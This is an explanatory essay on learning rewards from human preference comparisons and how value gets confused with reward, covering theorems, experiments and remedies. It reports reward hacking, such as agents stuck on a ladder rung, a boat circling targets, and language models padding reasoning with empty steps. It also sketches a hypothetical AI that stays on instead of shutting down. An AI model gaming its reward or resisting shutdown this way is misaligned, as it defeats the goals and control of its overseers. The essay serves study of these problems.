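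Checking how the proxy ranks the states wouldn't reveal the problem. At β = 0.15, the proxy still gives the goal about twelve times as much reward as the middle state. The machine stays in the middle state anyway, because it can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once every 17 steps.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome in this example if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The threshold for β is then roughly ε + 1/*M*. If the goal is worth 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average, a β of about 0.002 is enough to cause this outcome.

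The proxy doesn't have to be a uniform mixture, either. Suppose it is correct everywhere except in the middle state, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. The machine will then stay in the middle state whenever the average wait in the common state is longer than 19 steps.

### How value gets into a learned reward

A second theorem shows how an ordinary learning method can produce a β of 1. Suppose a person compares two one-step clips that start in the same state, and scores each by its bootstrapped return. The reward of the starting state is the same in both clips, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the final states, *s* and *s'*.

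A machine that assumes partial return explains the same choice by a difference in reward. With unlimited data, it can match how often the person picks each clip only if

$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

If chains of such comparisons link all the states, this holds for every pair of states, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

In the three-state example, a person choosing between staying in the middle and moving on to the goal will move on about 89% of the time, because the goal's value is higher by 2.1. The machine infers that the goal's reward is also higher by 2.1, but the reward is higher by 21. The person knows how good the goal is, but staying only delays reaching it by one step, which lowers the value by 2.1.

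With a reward learned this way, the machine stays in the middle whenever *M* is more than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 when ε is 1/15. The trip to the goal is worth making only when *M* is more than 1, so the machine fails for almost every value of *M* that makes the trip worthwhile.

The proof holds for any value estimates, including mistaken ones. If a person wrongly believes that some state leads to the goal, the machine will learn to treat that state as rewarding too. Longer clips contain more real reward, so the machine learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues say that this mixture also leads to severe misalignment, but they don't prove how β falls as the clips get longer. This gap matters because a β of 0.10 would do no harm in the example above.

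### What makes an environment vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make confusing value with reward dangerous. First, some states are ends with a high reward, but the machine can't visit them often. Second, some states are means with a high value but a reward well below average, and the machine can visit them without limit.

Changing ε shows how much the first condition matters. With *M* still at 20, the threshold depends on how long the machine has to wait in the common state:

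| Average wait in the common state | β above which the machine stays in the middle |
|---|---|
| 1 step | never stays |
| 2 steps | 0.63 |
| 5 steps | 0.29 |
| 15 steps | 0.13 |
| 100 steps | 0.06 |

If the machine can leave the common state at once, it keeps returning to the goal even when its reward is pure value. The second condition matters as much, because if the machine had to leave the middle state after one step, going around would beat staying in the common state for any β. Nobody has yet proved a general theorem based on these two conditions. Marklund and colleagues also expect real learned rewards to rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value.

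They also describe two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks again and again. Human therapists often ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI learned its reward from comparisons of therapists' transcripts, it might get some reward each time a patient resisted for a minute. The rewards end when a cured patient leaves, so the AI could earn the most reward by never asking for more than a minute. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

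In the other case, people want an AI to shut down, and it has learned to find steps toward shutdown rewarding in themselves. It might then stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual worry, which is that an AI will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Engineers had already seen the same pattern with rewards they wrote by hand. Marklund and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that got rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In 1998, a simulated bicycle that got rewards for moving closer to its destination learned to circle it.

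Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) give an early example with a learned reward in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and the agent learned to maximize that reward. The researchers then froze the reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

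In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits both of their conditions, because the agent can't keep going back for the key but can stand on the rung indefinitely.

The ladder is weaker evidence about human foresight than it seems, though. In most of the experiments, a program, not a person, compared the clips, using only the real game points earned within each one. The frozen networks were probably trained on the program's comparisons too, since the researchers picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the loopholes came from badly timed rewards. A clip in which the player gets the key may also show the top of the ladder, so the network may credit the ladder with points earned by getting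 the key.

Their human labels are better evidence that people reward the means to a goal. They told the people comparing clips to judge only the outcomes they could see. In Pong and Breakout, these people still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped agents in repetitive and pointless behavior. In Beamrider, though, human labels worked better than the program's labels, probably because people were rewarding useful steps.

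Failures of this kind lasted only when the reward was frozen. When the comparisons continued during training, new labels could lower the reward for a loophole soon after the agent started using it. This worked in Atari games, where a bad strategy is easy to see and does no harm while somebody corrects it.

### Why advantage does less damage

If people judge clips by regret instead of bootstrapped return, a machine that assumes partial return learns the advantage of each action and mistakes it for the reward. In their paper on this mistake, Knox and colleagues find that it is much less harmful. An advantage is never above 0, so a machine that collects advantages as rewards can total at most 0, and only by taking a best action every time. It therefore has exactly the same best policies as a machine with the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

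The three-state example shows the difference:

| What the machine collects | Staying in the middle, per step | Going around, per step |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 1.12 |
| Value | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| Advantage | −2.1 | 0 |

The value of the middle state is a forecast of the reward at the goal. A machine that treats this value as a reward collects it again at every step it stays there, but never receives the reward at the goal. Staying in the middle has a negative advantage, because it wastes a step and leaves the goal still one step away.

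Mixing advantage into the reward is also safe in any proportion. The same policy maximizes both the true reward and the exact advantage, so it maximizes every mixture of them, and there is no threshold like 0.126.

Using the advantage as a reward even makes learning faster, because the machine can identify the best action without looking ahead. It doesn't really need reinforcement learning, since it can just pick the action with the highest advantage. But this works only while the environment stays the same, as the example of the swapped doors showed.

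### When the advantage is only approximate

A machine never learns the advantage exactly. Knox and colleagues tested approximations of it in randomly generated gridworlds like the one in their delivery game. A computer produced the preferences from precise estimates of regret, so the experiments leave out human mistakes.

The approximate advantage still sped up learning. In 100 gridworlds, the researchers estimated it from 100,000 comparisons and gave it to a standard learning algorithm as a reward. The algorithm learned faster than it did with the true reward. Just picking the action with the highest estimated advantage worked even better.

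The danger comes from the overall level of the estimates. Comparing clips of equal length shows only how their scores differ, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step fits the comparisons equally well. This shift matters a lot in a task that can end. If every correct step scores 0.1 instead of 0, the machine can score more by going in circles than by finishing, as the virtual dogs could. If every correct step scores −0.1, the machine loses points by continuing and may end the task quickly, even badly.

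Knox and colleagues predicted that the machine would avoid ending the task if the loop with the highest total score had a positive total, and would try to end it if that total was negative. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 very small gridworlds. In only 75 runs did treating the advantage as a reward give a different result from directly picking the action with the highest advantage. They correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those.

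One remedy is to give the scores a fixed reference point by including clips that run past the end of the task, where nothing happens and every reward is 0. In 30 gridworlds with three-step clips, this made a large difference to machines that used the advantage as a reward. The added clips moved the best action's estimated advantage closer to 0, but not all the way, so some bias toward or against ending the task remained. Nobody has worked out what determines the best loop's total, so a designer can't assume that total will be harmless.

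### Step scores for language models

Treating something close to value as reward has already caused trouble in language models. Developers training a model to solve math problems can reward only correct final answers, or they can also score each step of the reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a second model to score the steps. They labeled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A high score therefore meant that a solution still seemed within reach, so the score was more like a value than a reward.

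They then gave the language model this score as a reward after every step, along with a larger reward for a correct answer. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, and by the end some steps were a single word or an emoji. In their example, such steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the whole solution received a total of about 146 points.

| Reward during training | Correct answers on the MATH test |
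|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and differences between step scores | 30.7% |

The 11.2% is from early in training, and the model got worse after that. In the last row, Gao and colleagues subtracted the next step's score from each step's score, so most of the scores cancel when added up. From any step onward, the model can then earn only that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps it adds. The score works like a value again, as a total for everything still to come.

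The experiment that produced these figures used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest models in the study had 7 billion. But other studies have found the same problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several in which models added correct but unnecessary steps to get more reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more and more "thinking" steps at the expense of solving the problem, and attributes this to adding up step scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists taking differences as one of the remedies that are now standard.

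Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should be advantages. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points from a promising start, and another raises it by 20 points from a poor start. Ranking by value can favor the first step because it had the better start, while ranking by advantage favors the second. Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage by how well a different model could finish the solution, because standard training already uses the model's own advantages. On models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, their rewards made training five to six times as sample-efficient as rewarding final answers alone, and accuracy rose by more than 6%.

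### What a chatbot's score measures

Chatbot training usually doesn't add up scores over a conversation. The methods that Knox and colleagues examine, including the one behind the original ChatGPT, use the learned score of each reply on its own and ignore later turns, which in effect sets the discount factor between turns to 0.

Ignoring later turns in training is hard to justify if the score is a reward. A question such as "Which version of the software do you have?" is useful only because it leads to a better answer later. Knox and colleagues suggest that the score is instead an advantage. If people prefer the question because they can see where it leads, its score already includes the later turns, so ignoring them in training does no harm. The engineers' code would be the same under either interpretation.

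The argument also works if people judge by bootstrapped return. When two replies answer the same prompt, their advantages differ by the same amount as their values, so both measures rank the replies in the same order. Likewise, a machine in the three-state example that used value as its reward would behave perfectly if it looked only one step ahead, because the harm comes from adding the forecasts up. In the middle state, it would compare 18.9 for the goal with 16.8 for staying, and move to the goal.

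Knox and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and didn't test it on a language model. The interpretation depends on whether people who compare replies think about the rest of the conversation. If they mostly favor whatever sounds good at the moment, then ignoring later turns leaves out how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and a chatbot may learn to please users even when that helps them less.

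None of these studies measured β in the reward model of a large deployed system, so they don't show how much value such a model contains or whether it is near a threshold. The theorems also don't apply directly to a chatbot that learns from one reply at a time, because it has no sequence of rewards to add up. They become relevant if a company uses the same scores to train an assistant over a whole conversation. If every good clarifying question earned a high score, the assistant might learn to keep asking them.

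## Ways to separate reward from value in human data

A machine could safely add up what it learns from people's ratings if it could first remove the forecasts in them. Marklund and Van Roy let people keep forecasting but have the machine learn the forecast as a separate quantity.

### Fitting two functions to the same answers

This method assumes that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return. It adjusts the reward function, *r*, and the person's value function, *V*, together until the logistic formula fits people's choices, whereas standard methods adjust only *r*. It can store both functions as tables if there are few states, or use a neural network to produce both if there are many.

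The same answers can reveal both the reward function and the value function because reward counts at every step of a clip, while value counts only where the clip stops. In the earlier example with three states, the common state has a reward of 0, the middle state −1 and the goal 20. A person with correct beliefs compares clips that last one step.

| First clip | Second clip | First score minus second | Source of the difference |
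|---|---|---|---|
| From the goal to the common state | Staying in the common state | 20 | Reward |
| Staying in the middle | From the common state to the middle | −1 | Reward |
| From the middle to the goal | Staying in the middle | 2.1 | Value |

A machine that assumed partial return wrongly treated the 2.1 as a difference in reward. Fitting both functions prevents this error, because the other comparisons show that the goal's reward is 21 higher than the middle state's.

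Suppose the person wrongly believes that leaving the common state takes 2 steps on average, when it really takes 15. This mistake changes *V* but not *r*. She expects to be back at the goal sooner, so wasting a step loses more value, and the 2.1 becomes 5.75. The 20 and the −1 stay the same because both clips in those comparisons end in the same state.

### The Alignment Theorem

A machine that acts for years needs a reward function that ranks whole futures, but people can only compare short clips. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives two axioms under which these comparisons are enough.

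Let ℓ be a lottery that gives each endless future a probability. Write ℓ ⪰ ℓ′ if the person likes ℓ at least as much as ℓ′, and *h* ⪰<sub>∂</sub> *h′* if she likes the clip *h* at least as much as the clip *h′*. The first axiom says that some reward function ranks the lotteries as she does:

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(S_t,A_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(S_t,A_t)\Big]\Big) \ge 0$$

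Roughly, she prefers the future with the higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, she prefers the one that gains more along the way.

The second axiom connects clips with futures. The person imagines how the machine will behave after the clip, π, and how the environment works, *P*. She likes one clip better exactly when she likes the imagined future that begins with it better:

$$h \succeq_{\partial} h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h')$$

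Neither π nor *P* has to be correct, but the share of time she imagines the machine spending in each state in the long run must not depend on where a clip ends.

According to the theorem, if both axioms hold, some pair (*r*, *V*) ranks all clips as the person does, and in *every* such pair, *r* ranks whole futures as she does. The machine therefore only has to find a pair that fits her answers, without any information about her beliefs.

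The proof measures each reward against the average reward per step, r̄, in the future she imagines. A clip is then worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\big) + \tilde V(s_n)$$

where Ṽ adds up everything above or below that average after the clip. Her beliefs affect both Ṽ and r̄. But r̄ is the same number at every step, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change how endless futures rank. False beliefs can distort the value function badly, yet all they do to the reward function is shift it by a constant.

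The long-run condition keeps r̄ constant, but it doesn't hold for people who think some mistakes are permanent. If someone believes that a robot that falls downstairs is broken forever, while other robots go on to reach the goal, the average reward she expects depends on where the clip ends. This matters because many of the mistakes people most want a machine to avoid are permanent.

The theorem also assumes that the machine has access to her preference between any two clips, including very long ones. She can make mistakes, as long as she picks the clip she prefers more than half the time. Economists usually measure how strongly people want things by offering them gambles. Long clips can replace gambles because the share of time spent in each state works like a probability. With short clips, the machine has to infer the strength of her preferences from how consistently she chooses, so the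 logistic formula has to describe her mistakes correctly.

### Two simulated people who disagree about walls

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people watching a robot on a five-by-five grid. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so that corner has a reward of 1 and every other square has a reward of 0. Both believe the robot gets closer to the corner on 90% of its steps and stays put on the rest. One knows the walls are solid, but the other thinks the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so places a high value on all the corners.

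Each simulated person compared pairs of short clips in which the robot moved at random. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. That is a lot of data for estimating 25 rewards and 25 values, and about eight times as many answers as real people gave in the delivery game experiment.

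Multiplying the value function by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning further, because when two clips differ greatly in value, a difference in reward has little effect on which one people pick. Suppose that one clip contains 1 more unit of reward than the other. If both end in equally good places, the extra reward raises the chance that the person picks that clip from 50% to 73%. If that clip also ends somewhere worth 8 more, the extra reward raises the chance only from 99.97% to 99.99%, and detecting such a small change would take an enormous number of answers.

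Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by removing every pair of clips that ended on the same square. When they instead used only pairs that ended on the same square, value canceled out and learning sped up, especially when the values were large. Alice's assistant could similarly ask her to compare two dinners that would leave her equally healthy. If she still picked the vegetables, she would probably like the taste. But she would have to believe that her health would be the same either way, which she couldn't learn from a picture of two plates.

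### When people use a different rule

Unlike the simulated people, real people may not follow the bootstrapped return rule exactly. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what happens with unlimited data when people choose by one rule and the machine assumes another. In the table, "works" means the machine learns a reward function that matches the person's goals.

| How people choose | Machine assumes partial return | Machine assumes regret | Machine assumes bootstrapped return |
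|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Works | Can fail | Works |
| By regret, with true beliefs | Works | Works | Works |
| By regret, with false beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| By bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Works |

The safest assumption is bootstrapped return. It also works for people who count only the rewards inside a clip, because the machine can set *V* to 0 everywhere.

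Assuming that preferences reflect regret can go wrong when people judge clips only by the rewards in them. For example, staying in a good state might give a tiny negative reward and leaving it a reward of zero, while every action in a bad state gives −1. Someone who looks only at the rewards in a one-step clip will prefer leaving the good state. A machine that treats this preference as a judgment of the best action will also leave, and end up in the bad state.

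A machine that assumes people choose by partial return can learn the wrong rewards, depending on which pairs people compare. Suppose action A has a reward of 0 and action B has a reward of 0.5. If most pairs show A ending in a state worth 1 and B ending in a state worth −1, people who use bootstrapped return will pick A in about 82% of those pairs, and the machine will wrongly learn that A has the higher reward.

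The results for regret hold only if the machine has a correct model of the environment, and only as long as the environment stays the same. Every method fails when the person judging has false beliefs about the environment. Suppose a viewer thinks the grid wraps around, sees a robot at the left edge step left, and judges it the best possible move. The machine's model has a solid wall there, so it can explain her approval only by a large reward for walking into the wall. Assuming bootstrapped return doesn't help, because her scores are sums over steps, with no extra term at the end that *V* could account for.

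This is a serious gap because regret predicted people's answers in the delivery game better than partial return did, and that comparison left out bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding another quantity for a clip's starting state so that the model can cover one version of regret. They also assume that people see everything that matters in a clip and never change their beliefs because of it, but a viewer who watches the robot bump into the wall would presumably stop believing it can pass through.

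### Changing what people are asked to do

An engineer can also choose a rule first and then get people to follow it. If people count only the rewards inside a clip, their answers contain no forecast, and the standard method can use them unchanged. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with partial return and regret in the delivery game.

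The researchers first showed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, with about 40 people in each group. Showing these values requires the true rewards, which an engineer normally doesn't have, so this experiment tested only how far people can be influenced. Next, they used practice and feedback to train people to work out a van's "score so far" (partial return) or its "biggest possible final score" (which ranks clips with the same starting point in the same order as regret does). Finally, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

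The table shows how many answers agreed with each rule. The training groups had 10 people each and the question groups had 9.

| What the researchers did | Rule they encouraged | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
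| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People's preferences matched regret more than partial return in every experiment when there was no intervention, so there was less room to move them toward regret than toward partial return. People trained in partial return followed the rule even though they didn't find it very convincing. They averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed with what they had been taught, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret.

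Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, which had a spaceship and different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people in that group found it harder to focus and thought they were worse at the calculation.

Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could easily be chance. The samples are also small and selective. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment, mostly for failing checks of attention and understanding.

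Better agreement usually helped the machine learn to drive well, but after people trained in partial return, the machine that learned from their answers often drove badly. Too few of the clips showed a van arriving early, so they didn't determine the overall level of the rewards. The machine did better once the researchers added 50 pairs that showed early arrivals, with answers calculated by a program. Badly chosen clips can therefore cause problems even when people leave out the future.

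The main doubt about this approach is whether it works outside a game. The participants could leave out future outcomes because the researchers had taught them what each event was worth, and they could find the "score so far" by counting. If salad simply looks better to Alice, asking her about immediate outcomes won't remove the forecast that makes it attractive.

The researchers also suggest collecting answers under several rules at once, so that a machine could learn both that winning a lottery is good and that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

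### Judging after the consequences

A person who rates an AI system's advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) reduces this guesswork by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. Training on these ratings significantly increased how much the advice actually helped, compared with training on immediate feedback, both in simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people. Users also stayed highly satisfied, and there was some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

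In terms of bootstrapped return, showing *k* more steps moves the forecast further away:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=0}^{n+k-1} r_t + V(s_{n+k})$$

Someone who expected a bad tooth to settle overnight would see a simulation of three days of pain before rating the advice to skip the dentist. Her false belief would no longer affect the rating, but if the simulator also underestimated toothache, the rating would be as wrong as before. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on a long chain of events.

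Ratings made in hindsight also don't isolate basic reward. If Alice is in good health after ten years of eating vegetables, she may rate the diet highly whether or not she enjoyed the meals. Her rating is closer to a return, which combines the taste with everything that followed. A machine could infer the separate rewards from many such totals, but only if the data varied enough, including people who ate vegetables and stayed unhealthy.

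Another option is to wait for the real outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's reply twice. It asks first just after a conversation about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, and again when the person opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation.

Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 conversations, rose in 8 and stayed the same in the rest. The average drop was 0.38 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The other four qualities they rated didn't change significantly, and with five tests, one result this close to the usual limit of 0.05 could well be luck.

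The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned it had been repealed. Another rated a reply more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the subject.

The gap between two such ratings resembles a reward prediction error, because it compares an early forecast with a better-informed one. It can show that a forecast was too high, but not how rewarding anything was. The second rating can also introduce new errors. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterward that one knew all along. Memory can also distort the second rating, as it did in the cold water experiment.

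The study tests the tool more than the idea. Most of the conversations were about homework, an email doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice, and nobody trained a model on the ratings.

### Training language models on regret

If people already judge by regret, a language model could learn from their judgments without anyone extracting a reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a method of this kind called RePO. It treats a reply as a series of steps. For the text so far, *q*, and the next step, *o*, they define regret as

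$$V^{*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o) = -\alpha\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - D(\mu,\pi^*)\Big)$$

Here π\* is the best policy, π_ref is the original model before this training, and μ is whatever wrote the text. The values include a penalty, of strength α, for straying from the original model. The logarithm compares how likely the best policy and the original model are to take the step. The popular method direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only this logarithm term. *D* measures how far the writer's later choices are likely to differ from the best ones, so a promising step has a higher regret if its writer would probably have made poor choices afterward.

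Adding a potential-based bonus to the reward leaves this regret unchanged, so the method doesn't require knowing which reward function is the true one, but it also can't be used to find out. It produces a better policy without showing which steps were means and which were ends.

Kim and colleagues compared RePO with several other methods on models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. One of these methods, KTO, learns from labels of "good" and "bad" and accounts for how people weigh gains and losses. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to another model's, and MATH measures how often a model's answers are correct.

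| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 1.7 billion | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard, 4 billion | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| MATH, 1.7 billion | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH, 4 billion | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO in all four comparisons and had the highest win rate on another chat test, AlpacaEval 2. But KTO, which doesn't use regret, beat RePO in three of the four. The size of RePO's lead over DPO is also uncertain, since DPO scored 63.7% on MATH with the larger model in another of the paper's experiments.

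RePO normally requires the probability that the writer would produce each word. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that sets this probability to 1 for every word the writer produced. On MATH, this version scored about the same as the full method, and it beat every competing method with two Llama models of 8 billion parameters.

These results provide little evidence about how people judge, because language models generated the chat comparisons and the mathematics comparisons ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. RePO may be a good training method even if its account of human preferences is wrong.

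### What each approach needs and gives

The approaches differ most in what someone has to know before using them.

| Approach | What it needs | What it gives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit reward and value together | Many varied comparisons and the right choice rule | Reward and value separately | People with false beliefs judge by regret |
| Compare clips with the same ending | Endings that people accept as equal | Reward | Some hidden consequence still differs |
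| Train people or reword the question | People who can tell reward from forecast | Answers that fit a chosen rule | People can't leave out a forecast they don't notice |
| Show simulated outcomes | An accurate simulator | A better-informed judgment of the whole | The simulator is wrong |
| Ask again later | Time, and a way to detect the outcome | A revised judgment | Memory and hindsight distort it |
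| Train on regret | Comparisons, and ideally the writer's probabilities | A policy | The policy stops working when circumstances change |

Combining these methods could offset some of their weaknesses. Comparing clips with the same ending is the most direct way to remove value, but Alice has to believe that the endings are the same, and a simulator could show her that. It could show her a month of vegetables and a month of some other food, each followed by the same medical results, and she could choose which month she would rather have. The simulator doesn't need to be accurate, because the case is imaginary and she only has to accept its terms. If she chose the other food, the assistant would have good evidence that she had been eating vegetables for her health.
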